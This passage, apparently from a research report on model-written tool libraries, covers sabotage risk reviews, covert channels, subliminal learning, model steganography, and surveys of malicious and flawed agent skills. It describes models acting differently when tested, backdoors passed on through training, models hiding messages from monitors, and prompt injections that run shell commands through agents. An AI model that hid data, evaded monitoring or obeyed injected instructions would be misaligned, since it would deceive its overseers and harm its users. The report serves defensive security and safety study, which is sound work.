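Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to act against their developer without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The factors in the formula are therefore not independent. If a model is better at hiding than Anthropic believes, tests will understate the probability that it is misaligned, and monitoring will also prevent less of the harm.

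thezvi accepts that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now but finds several of the other arguments weak. Misalignment that depends on context might be more dangerous than the general kind, for instance, because the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem, given that it discovered the break-ins during security tests only in a later review.

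### METR's reviews

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. METR (2026) reviewed a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and other internal material for this review.

METR's main disagreement was about how much Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour could detect. The model might act differently when it recognises a test, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent or clumsy sabotage, but much weaker evidence against a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet.

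The October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was more critical. The reviewers also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

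This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments didn't change any of their conclusions. If they are right that the risk is low mainly because of limited ability, their conclusion will become less reassuring as author models improve, unless monitoring and training improve too.

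## Covert channels through code and other model output

A tool can leak confidential data even if all its results are correct, and the person who wrote the tool may not need a direct connection to the machine that runs it.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the program can't access anything else, it can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Unlike bad work, which produces wrong results, a leak generally leaves no evidence.

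The *confinement problem* is how to run such a program so that it can't leak data. Blocking direct messages isn't enough, because the program's owner can observe its other effects. The program might leave the data in a file or encode it in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It might also vary the load it puts on the machine, which another program running at the same time can measure. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for effects like machine load, which nobody intended as a way to send information. Later writers also use it for leaks through storage.

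Isolating the program completely would solve the problem, but Lampson considered this impractical. He required that the program keep no memory between calls, and that any other program it calls be either trusted or confined. These conditions are hard to meet in a tool library. A tool that can write to an agent's notes can keep memory between calls. The executor model also reads the tool's output and may then send an email or open a web page, so even a tool in a perfect sandbox could leak data through the agent that called it.

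Lampson proposed that the customer should control what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices. Hiding the program's effect on the machine might mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Because this could be inefficient, he suggested a more efficient option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

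### Noninterference and the cost of perfect secrecy

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the goal a precise form in 1982. A system has *noninterference* if secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can see. For every public input p and every pair of secret inputs s and s′,

visible(p, s) = visible(p, s′).

The idea became a foundation for verifying military security policies, according to SRI, the research institute whose staff developed the theory.

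Suppose a tool reads a customer's file and contacts a bank only if the customer is in debt. Anyone who can watch the network learns who is in debt, even if the messages are encrypted. Each run looks normal on its own, so a tester has to compare runs that differ only in the secret data.

Many useful tools can't satisfy noninterference completely. For example, a tool that adds up confidential invoices reveals something about them to anyone who sees the total. Other leaks are avoidable in principle, but closing them adds a lot of overhead. In a 1975 paper summarised in a Purdue University lecture, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels would slow systems down unreasonably, whereas the other two kinds of leak could be stopped with little overhead.

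*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message at all, so the aim is to make leaks too slow to be useful and to measure what remains. *AgenticOS* (2026), a secure operating system design for agents, is also meant to narrow covert channels, with no guarantee of eliminating them.

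A slow leak can still matter if a tool runs often. At one bit per run, leaking a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 128 runs. Over 10,000 runs, the tool could leak 78 such keys, so its owner has to limit the total leakage over the tool's whole period of use.

### Traits that pass through unrelated training data

In Lampson's examples, somebody designed the program to leak. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model's output can also carry traits of the model itself, without anyone having put a message there. Their basic experiment has five steps:

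1. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every response that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a second model, the student, on the remaining responses.
5. They ask the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favourite animal.

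According to Nature Asia, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the training data was code instead of numbers. In another test, a misaligned teacher's student produced harmful answers even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. A simplified version of the theory shows why. Suppose both start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. If J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size.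 The overlap between the two movements is

d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the subject of the training data, and usually moves towards it. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait, and the argument fails if the two models start with different weights. Scientific American compares the weights to strings pinned to a board. Pulling one string towards the teacher's position drags others with it, but only if the student's and teacher's boards are very similar.

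### Replications and limits

Later experiments also found the effect, but their results differ on how fragile it is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, 50.4% of a student's answers contained "wolf" when the instructions matched those used in training, compared with 12.9% when there were no instructions.

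*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) contradicts the LoRA explanation, because it reports the effect when a whole model was trained. It also reports the effect between unrelated models, though usually much weaker. The table shows how often students trained on a teacher's numbers ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among those that did.

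| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

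Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, with preferences passing between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of the detailed experiments used very small models and simple preferences for animals, trees or colours. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

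More serious traits can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack when acting as an agent both transferred, although the results were sensitive to the exact set-up.

Filtering doesn't reliably stop the transfer, because the data may contain nothing that refers to the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters removed paraphrases that changed its meaning. A preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points in student models trained on unrelated text, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also used paraphrases to pass on a preference for tigers in Llama 3.1, a model in which Nief and colleagues had found no effect.

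All these traits passed through training, which changes the student's weights. Running a tool or reading its code doesn't change the executor model's weights, so the executor can't pick up the author model's traits in this way just by using the author's tools.

The risk arises when a company trains a model on tool code or on logs of agents at work. Developers commonly train cheap models on the output of expensive ones to pass on useful skills, and a tool library is a convenient source of that output. The risk is probably greatest if the two models share a base model. A reviewer who reads every file might find nothing to remove, but *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests also tracking where training data came from and testing the model that produced it for unwanted traits.

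### Whether models can hide messages

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking content. Unlike a trait passed on by accident, a hidden message needs a sender who puts it there and a receiver who knows how to read it. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures.

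Models can learn to exchange hidden messages when they have an incentive to. In 2025, Mathew and colleagues trained models to collude and found that neither oversight nor paraphrasing consistently prevented this. Newer models can sometimes do it without training. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), some pairs of leading models learned to pass on a secret through approved messages, despite instructions to keep it confidential, while other pairs failed.

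Whether a hidden message is recovered also depends on which model reads it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three of the cheaper current models to hide messages in 7,200 responses. From one set of 158 texts with hidden messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts, which may have helped it. A cheap executor model might therefore miss a message that an outsider could read.

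Evaluations usually count a message as sent only if the receiving model recovers it, which misses some successes. Tailor and colleagues found 168 responses in which the receiving model failed but a simple program could reconstruct the message. They also changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini still returned the original message for 44 of them. It had evidently guessed the likely word instead of reading what was there, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the whole message got through.

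Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to show that a model can hide messages in its output. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that the average benchmark scores of five open models fell by only 0.8% to 6.4% after they were trained to do this. The hiding was detectable in the models' internal activity, but customers of a commercial model normally can't inspect that.

Rewriting a text can destroy a hidden message even if nobody knows it is there. Dimgba and Williams (2026) tested this in *STEGOGUARD-LM* on 104 messages of one kind. Rewriting every response prevented full recovery of 103 messages. Rewriting only the responses flagged by a detector set to avoid false alarms prevented full recovery of just one. A more sensitive setting gave better protection but also altered 35 of 104 harmless responses. This suggests that a library owner worried about hidden messages should rewrite everything,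 but rewritten code can contain new mistakes and would have to pass its tests again.

### The open channel in every skill

An executor model reads a skill's instructions and the output of its scripts, so someone who wants to influence the model through a skill rarely needs a hidden message. Lin and colleagues distinguish text, which affects an agent's reasoning because the model reads it, from code, which adds to what the agent can do, and a skill often contains both.

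A skill can also leak data through the open channel, without steganography. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the saved skill sent private configuration files to an outside address by following a stated procedure. A skill can expose a password simply by printing it where the model or a log will record it.

A reviewer who reads a skill's instructions has a fair chance of noticing a plain request to send files elsewhere. A script's output is harder to review because it may include text from a web page or database that didn't exist when the reviewer approved the skill. Even a reviewer who reads every word could miss a hidden message, because each word may be harmless. An attacker has little reason to hide a message while an open one works, so covert channels matter most in libraries that already control where agents can send data.

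### How close the evidence comes to tool libraries

No published experiment appears to have measured how often covert channels occur in tool libraries or how well they would work there. The experiments on hidden messages described above mostly used prose, and the finding that code can carry traits concerns training.

The closest evidence comes from agent memory, the notes an agent saves in one session and reads in another. In *StegoMemory*, Mukhopadhyay and Nair (2026) asked 13 models to complete a harmless task while hiding an invented secret, such as a fake password, in the response. The agent's normal software then saved the response to memory. In a later session, an ordinary question retrieved the saved response, and the researchers tried to extract the secret from it.

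| Outcome | Share of 14,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Secret correctly hidden in the response | 41.2% |
| Still intact after saving | 29.8% |
| At least roughly recoverable later | 25.4% |
| Recovered exactly | 20.1% |
| Recovered exactly, with the task done and a monitor judging the exchange safe | 14.4% |

(Another part of the paper puts the average share of correctly hidden secrets at 56.0%, so the first figure is uncertain.)

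More secrets were lost during saving than at any later step. Mukhopadhyay and Nair suggest that software which summarises or compresses memories may destroy hidden messages without detecting them. A tool library would probably offer less of this accidental protection, because it normally stores code exactly as the model wrote it. Skills that agents keep rewriting might be an exception.

The 20.1% figure measures what models can do when told to hide the secrets, which they refused to do in about a fifth of trials. It doesn't measure how often an author model would hide data in a tool without being told to, or how often an outsider could persuade it to.

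## Surveys of public skill registries

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks, the models and often the flaws, so the failure rates don't apply to the skills people publish. Anyone can download skills from a public registry, so researchers can count the flawed ones. Their figures range from 0.16% to over 90%, mainly because they counted different things.

### Checking every skill in ClawHub

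The most detailed survey is *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It covers ClawHub, a large registry used with the OpenClaw agent. The team downloaded all 48,682 skills that the registry held in March 2026. The skills came from 17,130 authors, and 44.3% contained executable code, while the rest contained only instructions.

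The researchers looked for honest mistakes and set malicious skills aside. They were concerned with prompt injections that an agent passes on to a skill, where a flaw lets the injected text run as code on the user's computer. The survey had three stages:

1. Scanning programs flagged skills with outdated packages, unsafe handling of input, risky installation instructions, or code that might print a password or key.
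2. A researcher judged all 3,428 cases flagged by the four main scans, and a second researcher independently judged samples of them.
3. The team reproduced 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, then gave 200 other flagged skills to a live agent and exposed it to prompt injections.

Manual review removed most of the flags. For example, it confirmed unsafe handling of input in 315 of 848 flagged skills. A second researcher also judged all 848, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.645). They mostly disagreed about whether the agent or the person running the system controlled a particular setting.

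### Outdated packages that agents rarely reach

Most programs use packages that other people wrote, and public databases list the package versions with known security flaws. Li and colleagues could work out the exact package versions for 3,128 skills, and 49.6% of these used a version with a known flaw. The affected skills make up only 3.2% of the registry because most skills don't declare any packages.

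In npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a flaw usually becomes public after developers have adopted the package. In ClawHub, by contrast, 78.3% of the 1,555 affected skills had at least one flaw that was public before the author published the skill. These flaws had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version was nearly always available. The scanner had to fill in some version numbers. When the researchers counted only versions that the author had specified, the share was still 57.1%.

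Authors rarely repaired these skills. Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws remained. Authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had received a new version in the meantime.

Many of the flaws also came from the same few mistakes. Five authors had published lists of every package on their own computers, and these lists accounted for 85.8% of the flawed Python package versions that authors had specified exactly. One author had copied the same list into 40 skills.

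A flawed package is dangerous only if the skill uses the faulty part and an attacker can influence what goes into it. The number of skills falls sharply as these conditions are added:

| Condition | Skills |
|---|---|
| A package has a known flaw | 1,555 |
| The skill uses that package when it runs | 627 |
| Input from the agent can reach the faulty function | 47 |
| The flaw is of a type likely to matter for an agent, such as letting an outsider run code | 5 |

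Agent input could reach the package flaw in only 3.0% of the affected skills. The team tried 14 package flaws in the sandbox and could exploit none of them through the agent's input. An owner who treats every outdated package as an emergency will spend most of the effort on flaws that an agent can't trigger. Still, updating packages before publishing the skills would have avoided nearly all the flaws that were already public by then.

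### Flaws in the skills' own code

The 315 skills with confirmed unsafe handling of input make up 0.65% of the registry, but the true number is higher. A later scan of file types that the first had skipped confirmed 32 more, and the main scan covered only Python and JavaScript.

Flaws in skills' own code are much easier to exploit than flaws in the packages they use. In the sandbox, 21 of 22 such flaws were exploitable, and the remaining skill checked its input and rejected the attack. The agent passes input directly to a skill's own script, whereas the faulty function in a package may be one of hundreds that the skill never calls.

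However, the researchers chose many of the 22 cases to cover different types of flaw, so the cases weren't a random sample. They also fed the harmful input straight to the skill. The result shows that these flaws are exploitable once harmful input arrives, but not how often an agent would deliver it.

Eighty-one of the flagged skills include written instructions for the agent to pass material from users or outside sources to the vulnerable script, which makes malicious input more likely to reach it. Instructions to pass along such material were 2.3 times as common in flagged skills as in skills that the scan hadn't flagged.

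### When the agent runs the injected command itself

For the live test, Li and colleagues drew 200 skills at random from those flagged for unsafe handling of input. An agent running on GPT-4o mini used each skill while reading outside content that contained a harmless test command. The command ran with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%), but it ran through the skill's own flaw in only 10 (5.0%).

The difference comes from how the agent starts a skill. It writes a line of text that names the skill's script and includes the input, such as a city name. A program called a *shell* reads this line and starts the script, but it can also treat part of the line as a separate command. When the agent copied the outsider's text into the line, the shell ran the hidden command before the skill started. The attack did not depend on the skill's code, and 56 of the 97 skills had no confirmed flaw.

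The researchers checked this explanation by running the 97 skills again. With the shell, the test command ran for 92. They then had the agent start each script without a shell, so that the input arrived as plain text. The command ran for only 10, all of which had a flaw that the manual review had confirmed.

| Result in the live test | Skills with a confirmed flaw | Skills without one |
|---|---|---|
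| Command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| Command ran, but not through the skill's flaw | 31 | 56 |
| A missing package stopped the test | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked the command | 3 | 15 |
| The agent never delivered the command | 13 | 54 |
| Total | 70 | 130 |

The agent triggered the flaw in only 10 of the 70 skills that had a real one. The 5.0% is a lower bound because tests that stopped over a missing package were not repeated.

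Neither percentage applies to ClawHub as a whole, since all 200 skills came from the flagged group. GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than the models people use for agents in late 2026. In a small pilot, the stronger GPT-4o refused input that was obviously code, but the researchers warn that harmful input can look like an ordinary value. The shell problem may well affect skills that no scan has flagged, because it doesn't depend on the skill. Changing the agent software would fix it, but even a perfect review of every tool in a library would not.

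### Skills that are malicious on purpose

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched for deliberate attacks in 98,380 skills from two other registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. Their scan in January 2026 flagged 4,287 skills. They ran all 4,287 in a sandbox stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the 98,380. The registries have since removed all 157.

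About 70% of the 157 malicious skills were built mainly to steal data, and 10% to make the agent act against its user. One publisher produced 85 of them, each imitating a known brand, so there were far fewer attackers than malicious skills.

Most of the harmful material was in the written instructions rather than in the code. The main instruction files contained 84.2% of the weaknesses the researchers recorded in these skills. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern among honest mistakes. They estimate that 910 ClawHub skills have risky installation commands in their instructions, compared with 40 in an installation script. An agent doesn't automatically run a command it reads in the instructions, but a reviewer who checks only the scripts will miss most of these commands.

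The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, because each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% of that sample were attacks the sandbox had missed. This suggests roughly 80 more malicious skills, which would raise their share to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that never ran during the test. Nobody knows how many of these skills are harmful, but if a tenth were, the total would be more than triple the 157 confirmed.

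Smaller surveys of ClawHub found higher shares. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious skills (1.9%) among 3,984, nearly all from ClawHub. *ClawdPwned* reports 49 likely malicious skills (1.9%) among 2,556 for OpenClaw. According to *SkillSieve* (2026), another audit found 341 malicious skills (11.9%) among 2,857, but 335 of them came from a single campaign. The share of malicious skills on a given day therefore depends heavily on whether a campaign is under way and how quickly the registry removes the campaign's skills.

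### Leaked passwords and keys

Skills often need a password or key to use an outside service. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from SkillsMP and ran the suspicious ones with fake passwords and keys. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. The leak was accidental in 437 of these and deliberate in 83.

The most common accident, in 352 skills, was exposing a secret in the program's output. Programmers often print such values while debugging and forget to remove the line. An agent reads its tools' output, so a later prompt injection can get the model to reveal the secret.

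Li and colleagues looked for printed secrets in ClawHub and confirmed 22 cases, with perhaps 125 more that their scan had not classified. That would be 0.3% of skills, against 2.1% in Chen and colleagues' sample. The difference is probably due more to the methods than to the registries, because Chen and colleagues ran the skills, and some secrets appear only when a program runs.

In 107 skills, the author had written a secret, such as a password or key, directly into the files. Removing it from the original wasn't enough, because the researchers still found such secrets in more than 50 independent copies. The author has to revoke the secret to make those copies harmless.

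### Risks inherited from other skills

A skill can tell an agent to use other skills, which may have their own dependencies on packages and services. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, traced these dependencies through 1.43 million skills listed on SkillsMP in June 2026. They found that 8.9% of skills depend directly on another skill, 15.5% on a software package and 22.3% on an outside service. Only 1.4% have a field where such dependencies could be declared, so the researchers inferred most of them from the instructions and code.

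Skills inherited over 70% of their npm and Python packages from other skills. In an extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 declared no packages but depended on 1,754 through the three other skills it used.

Jia and colleagues also searched for warning signs, such as commands that download and run outside code. They found such commands in 6,097 skills, counting both the skills themselves and their dependencies. In 3,888 of these, the commands were only in a dependency, so a reviewer who read only the skill itself would have missed them. Across six types of warning sign, 60% to 78% of affected skills had the sign only in a dependency.

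These signs aren't confirmed flaws, and the researchers did not test whether an agent could reach them. Judging by the ClawHub results, many inherited package flaws are probably harmless in practice. Inherited malicious skills are more serious because they are built to do harm when an agent uses them. The researchers found copies of known malicious skills still available in another collection, where other skills could depend on them.

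### Why the figures differ so much

The highest figures come from surveys with very broad definitions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills as having at least one vulnerability. Its definition of a vulnerability covered malicious code, careless code and risky habits, including not specifying which version of a package to install. In *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models audited 2,500 ClawHub skills, and over 90% of the most popular ones failed. A single failed check in the first stage was enough to block a skill. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found at least one defect in 91.8% of 138,133 skill files, but most of the defects were packaging problems, such as a description that doesn't say when to use the skill.

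| Share of skills | What the researchers counted | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill | Liu and colleagues, 98,380 skills |
| 0.65% | Accidental flaws in a skill's own code, confirmed by reading it | Li and colleagues |
| 1.9% | Malicious skills, confirmed by hand | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 3.1% | Leaked secrets, accidental or deliberate | Chen and colleagues |
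| 13.4% | Critical warnings from a scanner | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues |
| 26.1% | Any vulnerability or risky pattern | Liu and colleagues, 31,132 skills |
| 49.6% | A package with a known flaw, among skills with identifiable versions | Li and colleagues |
| Over 90% | Popular skills that failed a strict audit by models | Guo and colleagues |
| 91.8% | Any defect, mostly in packaging | Zhang and colleagues |

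The reported rate of malicious skills depends most on whether a survey confirms that the skills it flags are malicious. The surveys of 31,132 and 98,380 skills used the same two registries about a month apart, and several researchers worked on both. The first found patterns that strongly suggested malice in 5.2% of skills, while the second confirmed only 0.16% as malicious, about one thirtieth of that share. Some of the gap is due to attacks that the sandbox missed, but many of the suspicious patterns also have innocent uses. For example, a tool for testing a company's security has to do things that look like an attack.

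The method that flagged 26.1% of skills can't reliably distinguish malice from carelessness, as the researchers acknowledge. They estimate that the true share of skills with at least one of the patterns they looked for is 23% to 30%. The 5.2% figure for skills with patterns that suggested malice may be too low, because the team excluded 17.3% of the skills it first collected. The files for those skills were gone, and registries may have deleted some of them for being malicious.

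Intent is hard to establish even in the most careful surveys. Li and colleagues classed a flawed skill as malicious only if it showed at least two of eight warning signs, such as hidden text or an attempt to send data somewhere unrelated to the skill's purpose. If a saboteur had planted a single flaw that looked like a mistake, they would have classed the skill as flawed but not malicious. The surveys therefore can't show how often models sabotage the skills they write.

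Whether an agent can reach a flaw matters mainly when the flaw is accidental. Such a flaw is harmless until the wrong input triggers it, so most of the 49.6% can wait for a routine update. A malicious skill needs no outside input, because its author has already decided what it will do.

### How many public skills models have written

Nobody has a good estimate of how many public skills are model-written. Zhang and colleagues found explicit signs of AI generation in 19,857 (14.4%) of the 138,133 skill files they examined. This is a minimum, since many authors don't mention that they used a model. If one in three model-written skills carried such a sign, for example, the true share would be about 43%. It is also impossible to tell from a sign how much a person changed the skill afterwards.

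The marked skills had more safety and portability problems than the others. This doesn't show that using a model caused the problems, because the people who publish marked skills may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they check their work. The sample is also uneven because one repository supplied 17,284 of the files.

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the development history of 72% of the skills that had a secret written into their files. They give no comparable figure for skills without leaks, so the result does not show that AI assistance makes leaks more likely. The controlled experiments on insecure code are much better evidence that models make such mistakes.

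### What public registries miss about private libraries

Many skills never enter a registry. Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, compared 18,463 skills from the skills.sh registry with 23,199 that developers kept alongside their projects on GitHub. They could trace only 16.0% of the project skills to the registry. Another 76.0% had no apparent link to it, although the matching method would miss renamed or heavily rewritten skills.

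Developers who take a skill from a registry usually treat it as a one-time copy. Most copies were nearly identical to the original, 53% were never changed after adoption, and copies rarely received later updates from the registry. A registry can therefore fix or remove a bad skill while the copies already in use stay unchanged. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem on SkillsMP, which by then had over 2 million listings and no record of which skills were copies of others.

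Even the project skills in that comparison were public. None of these surveys cover companies' internal libraries, such as Amazon's set of 44 diagnostic tools, and the risks there are probably different. Strangers can't upload malicious skills to a private library, so deliberate attacks from outside should be rarer unless the owner imports skills. But private tools may handle more sensitive data, and no outside researcher will scan them and report the flaws.

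The surveys cover security and packaging, but none measured how often skills return wrong results, though wrong results may harm a tool library more than any other failure. A skill that silently miscalculates one invoice in 200 could pass every security check described here. Registries don't record which model runs a skill or whether its answers were right, so only an owner who logs each call and checks a sample of the results can measure the error rate.

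## Provenance records and signatures in practice

In the surveys, researchers assessed each skill as it was when they downloaded it. A library owner also has to know whether the file an agent installs is the one somebody examined. Signatures and provenance records can help show that nobody has altered the file and that it came from a named source. They can't show that the file is safe to run, because an author can sign a tool that contains a deliberate backdoor or an accidental bug.

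### Following one tool from writing to installation

Suppose an agent writes a function that adds up invoices, and its owner publishes the function for other agents to install. Each step can leave a different kind of evidence:

1. The agent saves the code in a repository, which keeps every version of the source. Each saved version, or *commit*, has a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing the code changes the hash.
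2. A build service turns the source into a package and issues an *attestation*. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines this as an authenticated statement about a piece of software, whereas an ordinary signature covers only the file or its hash. In-toto is a widely used format for such statements. An in-toto attestation certifies that a named party performed a particular step on particular inputs.
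3. The owner signs the package with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature reveals nothing about how the owner made the file.
4. The owner enters the signature in the public log run by Sigstore, a free signing service. The entry certifies that the signature existed by a certain time. It also lets the owner spot signatures that someone else has made in the owner's name. Nobody checks the software itself before it enters the log.
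5. The agent that installs the package compares it with the signature and the attestation. If the agent skips this comparison, the evidence from the earlier steps protects nobody.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry standard that grades the build step. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

| Level | Requirement | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
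| L1 | A record of who built the package, how, and from what | Catches honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong version, but is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted service builds the package and signs the record | Nobody altered the package after the build, unless they attacked the service |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | The package very probably came from the stated source by the stated process |

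The invoice function could reach L3 and still add up the invoices wrongly. Even an accurate L3 record doesn't rule out the corrupted compiler that Thompson described. The build levels also don't cover how the source was written. Version 1.2 of SLSA covers this in a separate source track, which deals with the code's history and the controls on who may change it.

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes the same limit for SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore. None of them proves that software meets its requirements, that a person with authority approved it, or that it is safe. A signature can provide more assurance if the signer reviews each tool first, as the curator does in the signed quarantine described earlier, but the extra assurance comes from the review.

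### What changes when a model writes the code

Once an agent has saved the code for a model-written tool, a second build service can rebuild the package from the same source and check that the result is identical, as it could for any other program.

A model usually can't be made to write the same tool again in the same way. It may produce a different program from the same prompt, its developer may have withdrawn it, and the web pages or library entries it read may have changed. The library's owner therefore depends on a record made when the tool was written. A useful record would include the exact model version, the prompt, the material the agent retrieved, and the tests it ran with their results.

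Provenance records help most when something goes wrong. Suppose the owner of 1,000 tools learns that one model version often mishandles negative amounts, and finds from the records that this version wrote 30 of the tools. At $31 per tool, the price of the 600 tests in the earlier example, retesting those 30 costs $930. Without the records, the owner would have to retest all 1,000 for $31,000. A list of the material retrieved in writing each tool would narrow the search in the same way after someone finds a planted library entry.

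Provenance records have to be complete and accurate to be useful. A signature on a record shows who made it and that nobody has changed it since, but the agent software could have recorded the wrong model or left out a web page. Prompts may also contain confidential data. The owner can publish a hash of the prompt instead, but still has to keep the prompt itself, since nobody can work it out from the hash.

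According to *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), the provenance systems in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore cover who carried out which build or release step, but not the changes made while a person and a model write the code.

### Draft formats for recording model authorship

*Agent Trace* (2026), a draft from the coding-agent company Cursor, defines a format for recording which lines of a file came from a person, a model or both. *Predicate Specification* (2026), also a draft, extends in-toto with a record that agents would attach to every commit.

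| Information | Cursor's draft | *Predicate Specification* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Optional | Model and provider |
| Prompt | Optional link to the conversation | Hash |
| Retrieved material | No dedicated field | Hashes of the skills used |
| Tests | No field | No field |
| Human approval | No field | Identity of the approver |
| Signature | No field | Required |

The in-toto draft is much better suited to a tool library because its records are signed. Anyone who can edit an unsigned record can change which model it names. But the draft has a serious gap. It has no field for tests, so the owner can learn which model wrote a tool but not whether anyone tested it on, for example, a negative invoice.

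Cursor's format was still at version 0.1.0 in November 2026, and its own examples would fail its format check, which accepts only two-part version numbers. *Agent Trace* (2026), an assessment by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, reported early interest from teams in April and rated the format as worth exploring. A third draft, by Birkholz and Heldt (2026), would store the agent's whole session along with the code it produced. This would include the retrieved material and any tests the agent ran, but also the most confidential data.

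CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partners in 13 other countries on what a list of a program's components should contain at minimum. The July update added ten elements, including a hash for each component and a signature by whoever compiled the list. None of the ten identifies a model as the author of the code, and a company can name itself as the producer of a component that a model wrote.

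A separate document from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists further elements for AI systems. It covers software that contains AI, so it does not apply to an invoice function that contains none, even if a model wrote the function. The guidance is also voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

### How often developers record the model

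Linux kernel developers tried a much simpler record and then dropped it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to add a tag naming the agent and model version. Only a human could sign off on the change and take responsibility for it.

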